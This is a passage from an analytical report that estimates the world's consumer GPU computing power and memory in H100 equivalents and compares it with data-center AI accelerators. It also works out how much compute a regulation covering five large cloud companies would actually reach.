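|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.68% | Nov 2026 | 247 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.57% | Nov 2026 | 102 |
| RX 9070 XT | 1.68% | Nov 2026 | 389 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.40% | Jul 2026 | 190 |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 2.36% | Jul 2026 | 177 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1.78% | Jul 2026 | 352 |
| RTX 4070 | 2.16% | Nov 2025 | 233 |
| RTX 5060 | 1.62% | Nov 2025 | 153 |
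| RTX 5080 | 0.96% | Nov 2025 | 450 |
| RTX 4060 | 4.17% | Oct 2025 | 121 |
| RTX 3050 | 3.10% | Oct 2025 | 73 |
| GTX 1650 | 3.05% | Oct 2025 | 10 |

The average across these twelve models, weighted by share, is 176 trillion operations per second. The 2025 shares are out of date, but the trend since then is clear enough to correct for. The RTX 5070's share rose 65% in a year, from 2.23% to 3.68%, while the RTX 3060's fell by a fifth from 4.47% in October 2025. If the other RTX 50 cards gained share at the RTX 5070's rate and the older cards lost share at the RTX 3060's rate, the average is now about 187 trillion.

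Applying that figure to every card in the world would be unreliable, because the twelve models cover only about 31% of surveyed systems. The rest include the very fast RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but also many older cards, notebooks and PCs with only integrated graphics. Notebook versions don't always have a separate entry, but those that do can be as common as the desktop card. The notebook RTX 4060 had a 4.17% share in October 2025, the same as the desktop version.

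The sample is also unreliable. Steam picks systems at random and asks their users whether they want to take part, but HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes To GPU, RAM And OS* points out that Valve discloses little about its method. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) describes large monthly swings in the rankings. According to TechPowerUp, when the RTX 5070 led in February and September 2026, the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language had also jumped. The swings in those months look more like a change in who answered than in what people own.

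The data on AMD's cards are also weak. Tom's Hardware noted in late 2025 that the company's newest generation was missing from the results nine months after launch, possibly because of a reporting error. A year later, the RX 9070 XT alone had a 1.68% share.

### From Steam users to all cards

Steam has an estimated 150 to 200 million or more monthly users, according to Lilly, and some of them have no separate GPU. Manufacturers shipped about 115 million desktop boards and perhaps 77 million notebook GPUs between the start of 2024 and September 2026. These recent sales are about equal to Steam's monthly user base, so probably more than half of the 350 million GPUs are in PCs that the survey could not have reached in a given month. These GPUs are in offices, internet cafés, workstations, PCs whose owners play games from other stores, and old machines used occasionally.

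Cards in computers that don't run Steam are probably slower on average than the ones on Steam. A company that needs to drive four monitors buys the cheapest workstation card that will do it. Exceptions, such as a rack of RTX 4090s that a small AI company rents out, are few compared with office PCs.

The central case therefore uses a slower mix of cards than the twelve models. It divides desktop and workstation cards into five classes, and each class's share is a judgment informed by the survey.

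| Class | Share of desktop cards | Cards (millions) | Average 8-bit peak (trillion per second) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matrix hardware (GTX 1650, older Radeons) | 20% | 44 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Entry (RTX 3050, 3060, 4060, 5060) | 38% | 84 | 115 | 4.9 |
| Middle (RTX 3070, 4070, 5060 Ti, 5070) | 31% | 68 | 210 | 7.2 |
| Upper (RTX 4080, 5070 Ti, 5080, RX 9070 XT) | 9% | 20 | 380 | 3.8 |
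| Top (RTX 4090, 5090, RTX PRO 6000) | 2% | 4.4 | 740 | 1.6 |
| All desktop cards | 100% | 220 | 160 | 17.8 |
| Notebook GPUs | | 129 | 80 | 5.2 |
| Total | | 349 | 130 | 23.0 |

The shares of the two fastest classes matter most, and the survey helps estimate them. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 2.32% of systems in November had a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which would be 3.5 to 4.6 million PCs. That group includes the RTX 4090 and the much slower RTX 3090, but not the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. The guess of 4.4 million for the top class is about the right size. The memory data may be unreliable, however. TechPowerUp found that the share of 16-gigabyte cards had dropped by more than nine points in a month, with no matching change in the models, and suspected a bug.

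In the upper class, the RTX 5070 Ti, RTX 5080 and RX 9070 XT are together in at least 4.4% of systems, or roughly 7 to 9 million PCs. Counting older cards of similar speed, mainly the RTX 4070 Ti and RTX 4080, and PCs outside Steam could easily double that.

The table uses half the desktop average for notebooks. The specification database *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* lists the notebook RTX 5090 at 44 to 57 trillion FP32 operations per second, depending on how much power the notebook's maker allows, which is about half the speed of the desktop RTX 5090. The difference is smaller for cheaper models, but notebook buyers choose those more often than desktop buyers do.

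### The total and its range

The three cases combine the unit counts with different average speeds:

| Case | Desktop and workstation | Notebook | Total 8-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 million × 120 trillion | 80 million × 60 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 12 million |
| Central | 220 million × 160 trillion | 129 million × 80 trillion | 4.5 × 10²² | 23 million |
| High | 262 million × 190 trillion | 174 million × 95 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² | 34 million |

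The low average of 120 trillion would be right if half the desktop cards matched the central average and the other half, in PCs without Steam, were half as fast. The high average would be right if all desktop cards resembled the twelve models in the survey.

Estimating speed from the age of cards provides a check that does not depend on Steam's overall mix. This check assumes that cards sold in 2019 and 2020 average 60 trillion 8-bit operations per second, those from 2021 and 2022 average 130 trillion, those from 2023 and 2024 average 190 trillion, and newer ones average 230 trillion. Some evidence supports the last figure, since the five RTX 50 models in the November 2025 survey averaged about 259 trillion and people were still buying slower cards too. The other three are rougher guesses. Applying these speeds to the surviving cards from each year gives an average of 165 trillion in the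 central case, close to the 160 trillion from the five classes.

By the same calculation, the low case is probably too low. If graphics cards leave use quickly, the ones that remain are newer and faster. If 20% of cards were lost each year, 160 million desktop cards would remain, averaging about 180 trillion operations per second. At 5%, 262 million would remain, averaging about 158 trillion. The desktop total would then range from 2.9 to 4.1 × 10²² operations per second, a factor of 1.4, while the number of cards varies by a factor of 1.6. How long old cards stay in use therefore matters less for total compute than for the number of cards, and the mix of models matters more.

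Cards from before 2023 supply about a quarter of the desktop computing speed in this calculation. Excluding every card without FP8 would reduce the desktop total by roughly that share.

Ordinary gaming PCs with cards like the RTX 4060 and RTX 5070 provide most of the total speed. The fastest tenth of all units, about 35 million, provides about 30% of it in the central case, or 6.8 million H100e. This tenth includes all of the top and upper classes and the fastest 11 million or so cards in the middle class. The top class alone provides about 7% of the total. The 44 million desktop cards without matrix hardware make up 13% of the units and provide 1% of the speed.

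### What happens with a different speed

The next table uses the central case and changes only the speed used in the sum. The last column divides by the H100's speed in the same format, except in the bottom two rows, which divide by its dense 8-bit peak.

| Speed used | Total (operations per second) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 6 × 10²¹ | 90 million |
| FP16, 32-bit sums | 1.1 × 10²² | 11.5 million |
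| FP16, 16-bit sums | 2.3 × 10²² | 23 million |
| Dense 8-bit | 4.5 × 10²² | 23 million |
| 8-bit with zeros skipped | 9.1 × 10²² | 46 million |
| Advertised AI speed | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 million |

Many graphics card databases list the general-purpose FP32 speed first, so it is the easiest figure to use by mistake. It gives a total about an eighth of the 8-bit figure and makes consumer cards look far too strong next to data-center chips. An RTX 5090 does 104.8 trillion FP32 operations per second on its general-purpose cores and an H100 only 67 trillion, so the gaming card appears equivalent to about one and a half H100s. But the H100 was designed to do AI work in its Tensor cores, which are about 30 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as its general-purpose cores are at FP32, compared with eight times for the RTX 5090. Ignoring Tensor cores therefore overstates the number of H100s a GeForce card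 is equivalent to by a factor of 3.7.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that measurements of hardware progress should group Tensor-core operations with the others. They note that some studies that didn't do so found yearly growth in FP16 speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower than their own estimate.

Advertised speeds, by contrast, make the total too high. The doubling for skipped zeros cancels in a comparison with the H100 only if the H100's figure includes it too. Adding up the "AI TOPS" on product pages inflates the total further. That number is twice the dense 8-bit peak for RTX 40 cards and four times the peak for RTX 50 cards, which NVIDIA rates in FP4. Cards from 2025 and 2026 supply a little under half of all desktop speed, so the advertised total is about three times the dense 8-bit total.

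The switch to FP4 also exaggerates progress. NVIDIA's figures, which assume zeros are skipped, triple from 325 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 3070 to 988 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5070. In the same format, speed rose 52% in more than four years, and at that rate it would double in about seven years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a doubling time of 1.43 years for data-center GPUs in dense FP16. They criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, for mixing formats in the same way, which they say nearly doubles the apparent progress.

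GeForce cards run at half speed when they keep sums in 32 bits, which is the least obvious of these effects and probably the most important for training. When a Tensor core multiplies two grids of numbers, it adds thousands of products to a running total. If it keeps that total in 16 bits, small contributions can disappear. An FP16 number has only 11 significant binary digits, so once the total reaches 2,048, adding 1 leaves it at 2,048. A finished model often works despite such errors, but training depends on many small corrections, so developers usually keep the sums in 32 bits. The halving does not affect integer arithmetic, for which NVIDIA lists a single, full-rate INT8 speed for each card.

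Workstation cards do not have this limit. The RTX A6000 uses the same chip as the RTX 3090 and has only about 2% more cores, but NVIDIA lists it at 154.8 trillion FP16 operations per second with 32-bit accumulation, against 71.2 trillion for the gaming card. The RTX PRO 6000 is 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090 in this format. Since the same chip can run at the full rate, the lower GeForce rate looks like a product decision, most likely to protect sales of more expensive cards.

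For training, then, the central total is nearer 11.5 million H100s than 23 million. Workstation cards would raise it slightly, to a little over 12 million if they supplied a tenth of all desktop speed.

### An estimate from 2023

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) tried to answer a similar question from money instead of units. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took consulting firms' estimates of yearly GPU revenue and multiplied them by the computing speed that a dollar bought in each year. The rest works like the unit count:

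total speed = sum over years of (revenue × FLOP/s per dollar × fraction surviving).

AI Impacts' best guess was 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP32, with a range of 1.40 to 7.71 × 10²¹. For speed per dollar, it used trend lines that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had fitted in 2022 to a dataset of GPUs. The best guess uses the trend for all GPUs, the lower bound uses the trend for machine-learning GPUs, and the upper bound uses the trend for the GPUs with the best value for money. The estimates also differ in how long GPUs last. The best guess assumes an average life of six years, the lower bound assumes three years, based on experience in data centers, and the upper bound assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still exists.

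AI Impacts calls the survival figures highly speculative, and the revenue figures may be even weaker because they came from paywalled reports whose methods and scope AI Impacts could not fully check. At least one report seems to include integrated graphics, such as the GPUs inside Apple's devices. The total also combines gaming cards with data-center GPUs, so readers can't tell from it how much of the computing speed was in consumer hands.

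The AI Impacts estimate also mixes number formats. It adds 2.93 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for Google's TPUs, measured in a 16-bit format, to the FP32 total for GPUs, on the ground that the two formats cover the same range of values. The speeds are still not comparable, because the TPU figure is for matrix hardware and the GPU figure is mostly for general-purpose cores. The error is small only because TPUs make up less than 1% of the total. Multiplying the GPU figure by eight to get an 8-bit speed would also be wrong, since many GPUs in use in early 2023 had no Tensor cores.

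AI Impacts offered one check on its result, a comparison with the training of Google's language model PaLM. That training took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, about 0.01% of what the estimated stock could have done in that time, and AI Impacts found this share plausible. This check only weakly supports the estimate, since a stock ten times smaller or larger would also have given a small percentage.

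Applying this report's unit-count method to cards sold from 2019 to 2022 gives roughly 2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FP32 operations per second for the start of 2023. This is within AI Impacts' range but well below its best guess. Revenue from integrated and data-center GPUs could explain much of the gap.

Repeating the revenue method today would produce a much larger error, because data-center chips now account for most GPU spending and provide far less general-purpose speed per dollar than gaming cards. An RTX 4090 cost about $1,600 at launch and does 82.6 trillion FP32 operations per second, while an H100 has sold for roughly $25,000 to $30,000 and does 67 trillion. The gaming card therefore offers about twenty times as much FP32 speed per dollar. Applying a single trend in FLOP/s per dollar to all GPU spending would greatly overestimate the installed FLOP/s.

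## The consumer share of world AI compute

In September 2026, consumer and workstation cards accounted for about 35% of the world's theoretical AI computing speed, with roughly 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e) compared with about 43 million in data-center accelerators. The two totals were about equal at the end of 2025, and at the end of 2022 nearly all of the speed was in PCs. The data-center figures come from Epoch AI, so the meaning of these percentages depends on its method.

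### How Epoch AI counts data-center chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI mostly works backwards from money. For NVIDIA the calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ its average price.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, NVIDIA reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware, that the H100 and H200 brought in about 80% of it, and that they sold for about $28,200 each in 2024. Those inputs give 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's dataset, which uses quarterly inputs, gives 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

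Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom and does not disclose how many. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, then divides that by a chip price calculated from manufacturing cost and a profit margin of around 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

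Company disclosures provide some checks on Epoch AI's estimates. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huang's numbers would add around 0.9 million H100e to the total, or about 5%. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips was much further off, at 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon disclosed a little over 1.4 million. According to Epoch AI, most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

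Epoch AI's calculation excludes gaming GPUs because it starts from the revenue of NVIDIA's Data Center division. Epoch AI chose this scope to track the capacity available for developing and deploying AI models. This scope also excludes chips for self-driving cars.

The L40 is a data-center product that uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 gaming card. Epoch AI rounds its sales to zero for lack of information, but it divides all compute revenue among the chips it does list, so L40 revenue is counted as H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, enough to buy about 80,000 H100s. That is 5% of the data-center stock at the end of 2023 and 0.4% of the stock two years later, so the rounding has little effect on the world total.

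### From 15 million to 43 million

Epoch AI put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e when it released its sales data in January 2026. That figure was already out of date because the newest company accounts ran only to the autumn. Epoch AI's quarterly table adds up to 16.5 million by the end of September 2025 and has only partial figures for the last quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million H100e in that quarter, 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million from all makers. The stock at the end of 2025 was therefore about 21 million H100e.

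Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, around 20 million. Much of the difference probably comes from Amazon's chips. The table's figures for older quarters are still based on an assumed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and correcting them removes about 0.6 million H100e.

Estimates of growth in AI compute depend on the starting year. Epoch AI's best-known estimate is 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter, including a surge in 2023. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You starts from 2024 and finds growth of about 2.5 times a year, which is the better guide to 2026.

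If quarterly sales rose at that rate from 4.5 million H100e, they were about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Adding these to the 21 million gives a stock of 43 million at the end of September. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts a year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times, and applying that to the 16.5 million of September 2025 also gives 43 million. Both estimates use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In May, Epoch AI expected growth in 2026 to be similar to the previous year's threefold increase, which would put the September stock nearer 50 million.

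### What a rule for five companies would cover

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It splits NVIDIA's sales among buyers using analysts' estimates, the buyers' capital spending and NVIDIA's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue.

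Suppose a rule applied to those five companies and nobody else. It would cover 71% of the tracked stock, or 14.9 of the 21 million H100e. It would also reach much of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, since they rent most of their compute from large cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that the cloud companies buy no gaming GPUs, so adding consumer cards enlarges the total without enlarging the covered part:

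coverage share = 14.9 ÷ (21 + consumer cards).

| Consumer cards added (million H100e) | All compute counted (million H100e) | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 71% |
| 2 | 23 | 65% |
| 8 | 29 | 51% |
| 20 | 41 | 36% |

The figures of 2, 8 and 20 million are illustrations, but the last is close to the actual consumer stock, which was about 21 million H100e at the end of 2025. That stock gives a coverage share of 36%.

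The central estimate of 23 million H100e for consumer cards is for September 2026, so it should be added to the data-center stock for that month, 43 million. If the five companies still owned 71% of that stock, they had 30.5 million H100e, and the rule would cover 46% of the combined total. It would cover 56% with the low estimate for consumer cards, 12 million, and 40% with the high estimate, 34 million. The 71% is also uncertain, because an Epoch AI newsletter describes the five companies' share as "about two-thirds", which would lower these results by two to four percentage points.

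A government could regulate more owners. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses with their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Chinese companies own a further share. A rule that reached all of these owners worldwide would raise coverage from 46% to 65%, which is the most any rule for data-center accelerators could cover when the total includes consumer cards.

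Counting consumer cards also changes how much of the world's compute a national rule would cover. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A US rule that covered every accelerator on US soil would reach 72% of the data-center stock, but only 47% of the stock if consumer cards are included. People play PC games almost everywhere, so consumer cards are probably spread much more evenly across countries than accelerators are. Including them lowers both the US share and the corporate share of world compute.

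### A shrinking share of a growing total

Whether consumer cards will still matter in a few years depends on how the two stocks have grown. The table shows estimates of the consumer stock at earlier dates, based on the same central assumptions about losses and card speeds as before. This calculation gives 24 million H100e for September 2026, close to the 23 million from sorting cards into speed classes.

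| Date | Data-center accelerators (million H100e) | Consumer and workstation cards (million H100e) | Consumer share, 8-bit | Consumer share, FP16 with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 9.5 | 92 to 97% | 86 to 94% |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 89% | 80% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 15.8 | 70% | 53% |
| End of 2025 | 21 | 20.7 | 50% | 33% |
| September 2026 | 43 | 23 | 35% | 21% |

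The 2022 figure is a range because Epoch AI's sales table begins that year and leaves out every accelerator sold earlier, so it reaches only 0.28 million H100e by December. An older Epoch AI series covers only NVIDIA but goes back further, and its total at the end of 2022 is about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 0.8 million H100e if the speeds are 16-bit, as the figures for later chips suggest. The two series nearly agree by the end of 2023.

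From the end of 2023 to September 2026, the data-center stock grew about 27-fold and the consumer stock grew 1.8-fold, so the consumer share fell. No plausible error in the loss rates or card speeds could reverse that decline, but the size of the share is less certain. If the estimate for consumer cards at the end of 2025 is too high by a factor of two, their share was 33% instead of 50%.

The data-center column counts chips that makers have delivered, but a delivered chip may wait weeks or months for a building, power and cables. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The consumer share would then have been 56% or 63%, respectively. This correction is large because the stock is growing fast, so much of it is always new. For the same reason, subtracting retired chips, which Epoch AI does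 not do, would make little difference, since the chips it counts from before 2024 total only 1.6 million H100e.

The share will very likely keep falling. If data-center sales continue to grow by 2.5 times a year, the data-center stock will reach about 137 million H100e at the end of 2027. Consumer cards might then account for 27 million, or 16% of the combined total. Epoch AI cautions that spending may not keep rising so fast, since yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion. But even if sales stayed at their end-of-2026 level, the consumer share would fall to about 21% a year later.

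Although the consumer share has shrunk, the consumer stock has more than doubled since 2022. Coverage under the five-company rule rose from about 7% at the start of 2024 to 36% at the end of 2025 and 46% the following September. But over the last nine of those months, the compute outside the rule also grew, from about 27 million to 35 million H100e. That amount is the relevant measure of how much could run beyond the rule's reach, and the coverage percentage can easily hide it.

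### How the measure changes the answer

The 35% depends on counting dense 8-bit operations. With other speeds, the consumer share in September 2026 could be anything from a fifth to more than two-thirds:

| Speed used | Consumer cards (million H100s) | Accelerators (million H100s) | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, 32-bit sums | 11.5 | 43 | 21% |
| Dense 8-bit | 23 | 43 | 35% |
| Advertised AI speed for consumer cards, dense 8-bit for accelerators | 68 | 43 | 61% |
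| FP32, general-purpose cores | 90 | under 43 | over 67% |

The first row uses the format that suits training. GeForce cards run at half speed in that format, while the accelerators' speed relative to the H100 stays the same. Epoch AI describes its H100e conversions as "most accurate for model training", where arithmetic usually limits speed more than memory does. For GeForce cards, however, the conversion is least accurate for training, so 21% is the better figure for that use.

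The bottom two rows show honest mistakes that someone could make by relying on advertised speeds or ignoring Tensor cores. The FP32 share is a minimum because newer accelerators have even less FP32 speed per H100e than the H100 does. Epoch AI counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100e, but it has only about 12% more FP32 speed than one H100.

Counting 4-bit operations would probably lower the consumer share to a little below 35%, because the B300 triples its speed in that format, while Blackwell gaming cards only double theirs and older gaming cards gain nothing.

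Counting chips instead of speed gives consumer GPUs their largest share. If Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million AI chips is combined with 350 million consumer GPUs, the consumer GPUs would make up about 95% of all units. This share is useful for judging how much work it would take to inspect or register hardware, but it is a very poor measure of computing power.

Measuring compute in the right number format still misses part of what matters for running models. Li finds that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The newest accelerators have improved at this work by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. If consumer cards started with half of the total and their capacity grew by 15% in a year, their share would fall to 31% with 2.6-times growth in data-center capacity, and to 20% with 4.6-times growth.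 A trend in FLOP/s therefore probably understates how quickly data centers are gaining share in serving AI agents.

### Reasons to count consumer cards and reasons not to

The main reason to leave consumer cards out is that nobody controls many of them at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Matching that on paper would take about 26 million average consumer GPUs, belonging to almost as many people. Training a leading model requires chips in a few places under one management.

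Leaving out consumer GPUs also reflects the narrow focus that makes compute oversight practical. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, so regulators can track the chips that matter most for large-scale AI without touching phones, laptops and gaming hardware. Treating every gaming PC as AI infrastructure would remove that advantage and extend regulation to millions of households.

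A more common argument for excluding these cards is that people mostly use them for other things. Idle time and gaming do reduce any estimate of usable consumer compute, but use alone does not clearly distinguish consumer cards from accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operational stock at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for things such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's AI compute on such recommendations. World totals rightly include those chips, because Meta could move them to training a language model with one management decision. Redirecting 26 million gaming PCs would require a separate decision from each owner.

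Scattered ownership matters much less for running a model than for training one. Individual owners of consumer cards can run and adapt capable models whose developers have published the weights. Epoch AI describes these open-weight models as not too far behind the leaders in quality and thinks demand for them may be surging. A rule for five cloud companies does not cover a copy on a home PC. One suitable card is enough to run a small model, so the number of cards outside the rules roughly limits how many people could use the model at the same time.

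A longer-term reason to count consumer cards is that, as Sastry and colleagues warn, consumer hardware may become harder to separate from the compute that concerns regulators. In 2024 they considered training spread over very many machines infeasible, but saw nothing in principle that rules out training on large numbers of linked gaming GPUs. They accepted that it would be slower but doubted that this would deter everyone. If such training became practical, a total without consumer cards would omit the hardware it used.

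Whether to count consumer cards therefore depends on the question. Counting accelerators alone makes sense for estimating who can train the next leading model, or how much of that capacity a license or a reporting duty would reach. On that count, the five-company rule covers 71%. Consumer cards belong in the total when estimating how much hardware could still run AI if every data center obeyed the rules, for example after a developer has published a model that a government considers dangerous. With those cards included, the same rule covers 46%, so the 71% figure would overstate its reach by 25 percentage points.

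## Memory: which models a consumer card can train, adapt or run

Consumer cards account for about 35% of the world's theoretical AI computing speed, but a card can use its speed only on data it can reach quickly. A GPU normally keeps the weights of the model it is running or training in its own memory. If the weights don't fit, it has to fetch them from the PC's main memory over a far slower connection, or it can't run or train the model.

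The 350 million consumer and workstation GPUs have roughly 3 billion gigabytes (GB) of memory in total, equal to that of 38 million H100s. But most of that memory is on cards with 4 to 12 GB each, while an H100 has 80 GB.

### How much memory the cards have

Memory capacity limits the size of the model, and bandwidth limits how fast the chip can read it. The last column of the table shows each chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput divided by its bandwidth, which is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte.

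| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | 8-bit operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 8 | 272 | 445 |
| RTX 3060 | 12 | 360 | 283 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 672 | 367 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 or 16 | 448 | 424 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | 960 | 469 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 936 | 304 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 655 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 468 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 96 | 1,792 | 562 |
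| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 591 |
| B300 | 288 | 8,000 | 562 |

Most gaming cards have at least as much memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed as the data-center chips, but they are short of memory capacity. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same chip design as the RTX 5090 and three times the memory, so capacity is partly a product decision.

Consumer and data-center GPUs also use different types of memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA began putting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the chip, into data-center GPUs in 2016. Gaming and workstation cards still use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists high memory bandwidth among the features that make a chip an AI chip, along with matrix units and support for formats such as FP16, both of which every RTX card has.

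Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed in both data-center and gaming GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth in NVIDIA's data-center GPUs double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, compared with 1.43 years for FP16 speed. The memory capacity of top gaming cards has grown even more slowly, from 24 GB in 2020 to 32 GB in 2025, while their 8-bit speed almost tripled.

The Steam survey's memory figures are as erratic as its card rankings, which makes it hard to tell from them how many people have enough memory for a given job. In July 2026, according to Tbreak, 25.9% of systems had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.32% had 8 GB. By November, HardverFokusz.hu reports, the 16 GB share had fallen to 17.07% and the 8 GB share had risen to 35.01%. Digital Foundry suspects a sampling error or a change in detection.

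The July figures are probably too high. TechRadar notes that the 16 GB share was only 6.8% in August 2025, and HotHardware points out that the most common cards are older, cheaper models with less memory. A change in the survey's method may explain part of the jump. PC Gamer reported in early 2026 that Valve had fixed a fault in how Steam read the memory of some cards. Valve also changed Steam to report the graphics chip with the most memory when a PC has several. Integrated graphics can claim much of a PC's main memory, so Steam could sometimes report an integrated chip with 16 GB instead of a graphics card with 8 GB. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* attributes some of the rise to better reporting of AMD's Radeon graphics.

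The table compares the survey with an estimate for all 350 million GPUs. The estimate assigns each of the five speed classes the memory typical of its cards, such as 8 GB for an RTX 4060 and 16 GB for an RTX 5080. It assumes that half of notebook GPUs have at least 8 GB and 5% have at least 16 GB.

| Memory | Steam, July 2026 | Steam, November 2026 | Estimate for all GPUs | Units (millions) | H100e (millions) |
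|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 77% | at least 75% | 70% | 240 | 20 |
| 16 GB or more | 36% | at least 19% | 12% | 40 | 7 |
| 24 GB or more | at least 5% | at least 2% | 2% | 7 | 2 |

The 8 GB row is fairly reliable, since both surveys agree on it, but the 16 GB row could be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the consumer share depends heavily on how much memory a job needs. For a job that needs 16 GB on one card, consumer GPUs provide about 7 million H100e, compared with 43 million in data-center accelerators, or 14% of the total. For a job that needs 24 GB, they provide about 4%.

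### Training a model from scratch

Training takes far more memory than running the same model, because the computer has to store several numbers for each weight. These numbers are usually:

- the weight itself, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which tells the computer which way to adjust the weight, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight in 32 bits, so that tiny adjustments don't disappear in rounding (4 bytes)
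- two running averages of past gradients, which the common training method Adam uses to set the size of each adjustment (8 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs:

7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB.

This excludes the activations, the intermediate results saved during the forward pass through the network to calculate the gradients. Software can discard most of them and recompute them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

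By this measure, an 8 GB card can train a model of at most 0.5 billion parameters. The limit is 1.5 billion for a 24 GB card, 2 billion for an RTX 5090 and 5 billion for a single H100. Data centers train larger models by splitting them across many closely linked chips, which is much harder with gaming cards.

A single card can train a model that exceeds its own memory by offloading, which means keeping part of the data in the PC's main memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the card could keep the 14 GB of 16-bit weights and send each gradient to main memory as soon as it is ready. The PC's processor would then update the higher-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and send back new 16-bit weights. The card needs only 14 GB plus room for activations, but main memory has to hold at least 84 GB.

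The time offloading adds depends on how much data the model processes between updates. On an RTX 5090, sending 14 GB each way takes about 0.2 seconds per direction. The update takes longer because the PC's processor reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter, or 196 GB, which takes more than 2 seconds at the 90 GB per second of a good desktop PC. If each update uses about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the card's arithmetic takes around 4 seconds at 40% of its peak speed. Offloading then increases the total time by about half, or less if the software overlaps the offloading work with the card's arithmetic.

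Few gaming PCs have enough main memory for this. In the November survey, 41.39% of systems had 16 GB and 37.38% had 32 GB, so at most 21% had more.

Fast storage drives can hold data that doesn't fit in main memory. *Ratel* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used them to fine-tune a model with 175 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 in a machine with 256 GB of main memory. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the system was 2.32 times as fast as earlier offloading software. The 175-billion-parameter model needs 2.8 trillion bytes for the data structures used in training. A single drive that moves 7 GB per second would take over 11 minutes to read and write what one update requires, so this approach needs many drives and a lot of time.

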